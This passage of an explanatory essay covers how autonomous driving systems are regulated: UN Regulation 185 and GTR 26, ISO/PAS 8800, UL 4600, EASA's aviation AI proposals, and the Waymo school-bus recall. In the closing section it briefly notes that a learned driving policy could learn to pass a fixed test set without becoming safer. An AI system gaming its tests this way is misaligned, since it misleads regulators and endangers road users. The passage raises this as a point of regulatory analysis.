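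The board can also attach conditions to its approval, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the release gradually, or limiting how many miles the fleet drives in each city. Suppose reviewers believe that a release causes at most one serious injury per million miles, but aren't certain. With a limit of 100,000 miles, they would expect at most 0.1 serious injuries before looking at the data again. The limit reduces the total harm if the safety case is wrong, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian who meets one of the cars.

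The criteria apply to any driving software, including a policy trained by reinforcement learning. None of them covers how well a network estimates its own uncertainty. Any mention of confidence refers to the reviewers' confidence in their own estimates.

### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They share a technical foundation but rest on different treaties, which explains much of the confusion about when they take effect:

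| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Where it matters most | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Who reviews the safety case | The authority that approves vehicle types | An assessor designated under national rules |
| Legal effect | Binding in countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A model for national law |
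| Start | About the end of January 2027 | Depends on each country |

The United Nations (2026) issued the official notice for Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. Under the notice, the regulation is adopted and enters into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which doesn't fit the notice.

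The other instrument became an official UN regulation when the members voted for it, but the vote alone doesn't bind carmakers. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is then expected to begin putting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. China told the UN's working group that it was preparing a national regulation with additional, more detailed provisions. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with public comments open until July 2027.

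Both instruments require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, combined these requirements by defining unreasonable risk as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle poses. The EU's 2022 definition omits "carefully", so the UN comparison is stricter.

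Who counts as being at risk is not fully settled. In May 2026, Sentient Futures proposed including animals among "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts noted that the draft already lists animal behaviours a system may encounter. Some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to discuss it further.

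To show that a system meets the standard, a manufacturer needs a safety management system (company-wide processes for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents) and a safety case with evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads. The authority reviews the case and audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks.

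A manufacturer that uses simulation must also show that the simulator is credible. Earlier UN guidelines break credibility into five questions:

- What can the simulator represent?
- How closely do its results match measurements?
- Are its data and algorithms sound?
- Do the people using it have the right training and experience?
- Does it suit the operating domain and the claim that it has to support?

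If the claim is about whether a camera can detect a pedestrian at dusk, a simulator that predicts braking distances well could pass the second question but fail the last.

After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report serious safety events. Crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so the European Commission tested whether other measurements could help, using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The first figure is close to the best average score in the Moon-landing comparison. As with the detectors in that comparison, most alarms would be false because crashes are rare.

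### How the UN rules treat a learned policy

The UN rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operating domain, regardless of how they were built. They therefore apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning if it performs that task. Specific requirements for end-to-end systems like the delivery car's are still under discussion.

In October 2026, Japan proposed a process for developing rules for end-to-end driving systems. The proposal lists benefits of these systems, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It also lists concerns that people can see little of how a system reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. Experts would identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules.

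The Netherlands has suggested regulating the organisation instead of the network. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed "AI management system" would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to repeat the approval for each model update. That would suit a company that retrains often, but it relies on an argument already used for ordinary software, that a careful process is enough evidence. Even with a good process, retraining can make a policy worse in some situations, so each new policy would still need some testing, even if the authority didn't do it.

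In March 2026, China submitted papers to the UN's group on artificial intelligence about managing uncertainty and estimating risk while a car drives. A manufacturer could already include a monitor based on uncertainty estimates in its safety case, but it would have to show how many unsafe actions the monitor catches in time.

### The industry's own standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers some of what ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave out about learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Developers who follow it have to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, manage the training and test data as carefully as other safety-related work, analyse the causes of wrong outputs, and write an assurance argument. They also have to keep checking the component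 after release.

In this process, the delivery car's developers would list the rain cape as a possible cause of wrong outputs. They would have to explain whether the data contain enough rain capes, how they tested the network on them, and what else protects a person wearing one. Developers derive a target error rate from the vehicle's own safety requirements, since ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a maximum for all networks.

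ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in general, so it does not exclude reinforcement learning, but its dataset requirements fit recorded images better than experience generated by a simulator. AMLAS-RL, described in the previous section, had to adapt its data stage for this reason. Developers can use uncertainty estimation as one of the measures under ISO/PAS 8800, but they still need evidence that it works.

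UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists many topics that the case must address, including training data and how a learned component behaves on unfamiliar inputs. A developer who thinks a topic doesn't apply must explain why. The lists are partly a source of defeaters, because they make developers consider problems that earlier engineers have met. Someone independent of the development team must assess the case, and during operation the developer must track indicators that could show the case's claims to be false.

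UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a training method, so it can apply to reinforcement learning. It also doesn't require a particular kind of uncertainty estimate or set an acceptable level of risk. Two developers could therefore both follow it while aiming for very different rates of harm.

### Aviation limits the technology first

Aviation authorities are taking a narrower approach. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposals for judging whether artificial intelligence in aviation is trustworthy, open for consultation until February 2026. The proposals cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and networks that learn from existing data. EASA left reinforcement learning for later work, as it had in a 2024 concept paper.

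The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing a companion process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposals. Its first version covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known answers and freeze it before use. That would include a frozen network trained on labelled photographs to recognise runways, but not the delivery car's policy if it learned by trial and error in a simulator, even if its weights never changed after release.

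The ACAS Xu networks from the section on proofs are closer to what is accepted today, because the table they replaced gives a known answer for each input. An assessor could check where the network departs from the table and whether the departures matter, but could not do this for a policy that learned its own way of driving, because there is no table to compare it with.

EASA gives uncertainty a clearer role than the road rules do. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for monitoring of whether inputs lie within the operating domain and whether outputs reach a specified confidence level. Such monitoring suits a system with a human pilot who can take over after a warning. It helps less in a driverless car, where the fallback also has to be automatic and may have only a second to act.

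The UN rules let a manufacturer propose almost any technology and argue that it is safe, while the aviation proposals accept only the kinds of learning that engineers have the best-developed methods to assure. The narrower route gives assessors more to check, but it delays any benefit from the methods it excludes. The difference also reflects what is at stake, since an aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car often can.

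### The school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. The school district in Austin then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. According to the district, five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

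The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company continued to operate. In December, Waymo filed a recall of just over 3,000 cars, which consisted of a software update. More violations followed, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, opened its own investigation.

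Waymo had good evidence on average risk. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, and it reported no injuries from the school-bus violations. Human drivers don't set a high standard here, since surveys of American bus drivers suggest that cars illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year.

A fleet's crash rate can't show whether its unsafe actions are acceptably rare, though. Suppose each illegal pass has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a child. Twenty passes would then cause an expected 0.002 injuries, too few to notice among the injury crashes in Waymo's record. The behaviour would still expose children to a known, avoidable risk, and each car with the same software might repeat it.

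American law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. The investigators applied that standard to one behaviour without first asking whether the fleet as a whole was safer than human drivers. The risk from a behaviour can therefore look unreasonable because the behaviour breaks a clear rule, threatens people who can't protect themselves, and continues after the company knows about it. The case is weaker as a legal precedent because Waymo filed the recall itself and no court had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

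It also shows why Waymo needs several criteria. Collision-avoidance testing starts with a conflict caused by someone else, so it wouldn't naturally include a car that drives past a stationary bus. Testing for the rules-of-the-road criterion would include this case if Waymo tested enough kinds of bus, street and stop sign. Field safety is supposed to catch what the tests miss, and it allows the company to suspend all or part of its service. Outsiders can't see some of the targets, including how many violations should trigger a suspension.

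The same question arises under the UN rules, where the engineering organisation SAE proposed guidance on when a fault found during operation poses an unreasonable risk. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the manufacturer would analyse how often the fault occurs and how severe it is, and the fault would count as an unreasonable risk only if this analysis showed an unreasonable risk. This criterion is circular and does not specify how much risk is unreasonable.

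### Who sets the limit

It makes sense to judge the evidence as a whole, because road tests, simulation and proofs each leave gaps that the others can partly fill. A fixed set of tests would also become a target for training, and a policy could learn to pass it without getting safer in other situations. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the UN approach as a structured argument in place of a single performance figure. This lets an assessor ask for more evidence where the argument for a particular car is weakest.

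The drawback is that the manufacturer can end up choosing the standard it is judged by as well as the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the comparison with a "competent and careful" driver. No single approach would be presumed better.

Suppose a city's human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles, and its careful drivers cause 2. A driving policy with a rate of 3 would pass if its manufacturer derived the benchmark from the crash statistics and adjusted them too little for careless driving. It would fail if the benchmark came from a good model of an attentive driver. The manufacturer could describe either method clearly and support it with good data. An authority can reject the first benchmark, but it needs the expertise to see what is wrong with it and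 a reason that will hold up if the manufacturer objects.

The text of Regulation No. 185 may make that harder. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. British officials have also considered letting a supplier obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model, but they warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The guidance meant to help authorities apply the rules could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is about two months after the regulation is due to enter into force.

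I think the critics are right about the limit and the defenders are right about the evidence. An authority could set the tolerable rate of harm, specify which driver the system is compared with, and list behaviours it won't accept however low the crash rate. Manufacturers could still choose how to show that they comply. The EU partly does this with its indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours, but manufacturers may replace that figure. Britain began consulting in June 2026 on the principles that will define its own standard.

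Favarò and colleagues fairly object to fixing numbers too early, since a limit on a badly chosen measurement could reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a limit on injury crashes alone would not have stopped the cars from passing school buses. But this is a reason to choose the measurements carefully and in public, rather than to avoid setting limits. The UN's experts have put end-to-end systems and the assessment of the "competent and careful" driver on the agenda for their December 2026 meeting in The Hague.
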